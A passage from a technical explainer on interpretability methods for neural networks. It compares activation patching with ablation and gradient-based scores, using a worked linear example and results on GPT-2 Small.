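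A suitable test for a Fisher score would randomize only the layers after the activation, several times, and compare the original score with the resulting range. Keeping the activations fixed separates the effect of what the later layers learned from the effect of how the activations vary. The architecture can also concentrate the gradient in a few directions. Bell trained a transformer whose final logits were computed from only 64 or 128 entries of a 768-entry activation. The top 128 directions then held over 99% of the squared gradient, compared with 21–24% in an ordinary transformer of about the same size.

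### Why patching and ablation disagree

Two interventions can also contradict each other even when every derivative is exact. Khemais gives an example in which two components contribute a and b, and the model outputs yes if y = a + b is positive and no if it is negative. On one prompt, a = b = 1, so y = 2. On another, a = b = −0.5, so y = −1. The table shows what happens to the second prompt.

| Change to the second prompt | y | Answer |
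|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Copy a from the first prompt | 0.5 | Yes |
| Set a to zero | −0.5 | No |

Copying either component (patching) reverses the answer, but removing either one (ablation) doesn't, so the two methods disagree about how much each component matters. The function is linear, with a gradient of 1 for both components everywhere, so curvature doesn't cause the disagreement.

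Patching changes y by the gradient times the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, and ablation changes it by minus the gradient times the component's current value. Khemais proves that neither effect's size limits the other's. If a component contributed −2 on both prompts, patching it would leave y unchanged, but removing it would raise y by 2.

Khemais compares patching with edits to the weights. The disagreement depends on whether the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with a value from another prompt, not on whether the researcher edits weights or activations. Khemais proves that, for a single component on a given input, removing a direction from the component's output weights produces exactly the same later values in the network as removing that direction from its activation.

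An attention head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so removing the head also changes the MLP's output. When several components are removed, adding up their separately recorded contributions misses this interaction. Khemais measured the interaction in small transformers trained on an artificial task, across 39 combinations of ablations. The larger it was, the worse the additive model predicted the edited network's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 combinations, a threshold seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones, but it did not hold in the other 25.

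Guo and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They tested the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predicted tokens. This MLP ranked first of the 24 components under their method, which compares replacement with removal, but ninth when components were scored by setting them to zero and 13th under the gradient-based method AtP∗.

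To find out what information the MLP was transmitting, they varied which prompt the replacement came from. They measured the effect as the mean squared change in the answer's margin, divided by twice the margin's variance across prompts. The effect fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the other prompt expressed the same relation, such as ownership, but only to 0.172 when it had the same subject. The first MLP therefore seems to carry information mainly about the relation. Resetting the later layers to their original outputs removed 82% of the effect, so most of it depended on how those layers processed the new information.

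Guo and colleagues interpret a larger effect from replacement than from removal as a sign that a component carries content specific to the task. But a simple linear component can produce the same pattern. If its contribution has mean μ and variance σ², and the replacement comes from an independent prompt, the average squared changes are

replacement: 2σ²

removal: σ² + μ²

If a contribution has a mean of zero, replacing it has twice the effect of removing it, because replacement takes away one varying contribution and adds another. The ratio for the first MLP was 2.31, not far above this limit of 2. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the MLP's contribution varies between prompts in ways that matter, but weaker evidence that the MLP has a special kind of role.

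Researchers should choose an intervention that fits their claim. Patching between two prompts suits a claim about why the model's answers to them differ, and ablation suits a claim that a component is necessary. Before comparing a gradient score with the effect of either intervention, researchers should multiply the gradient by the change the intervention makes.
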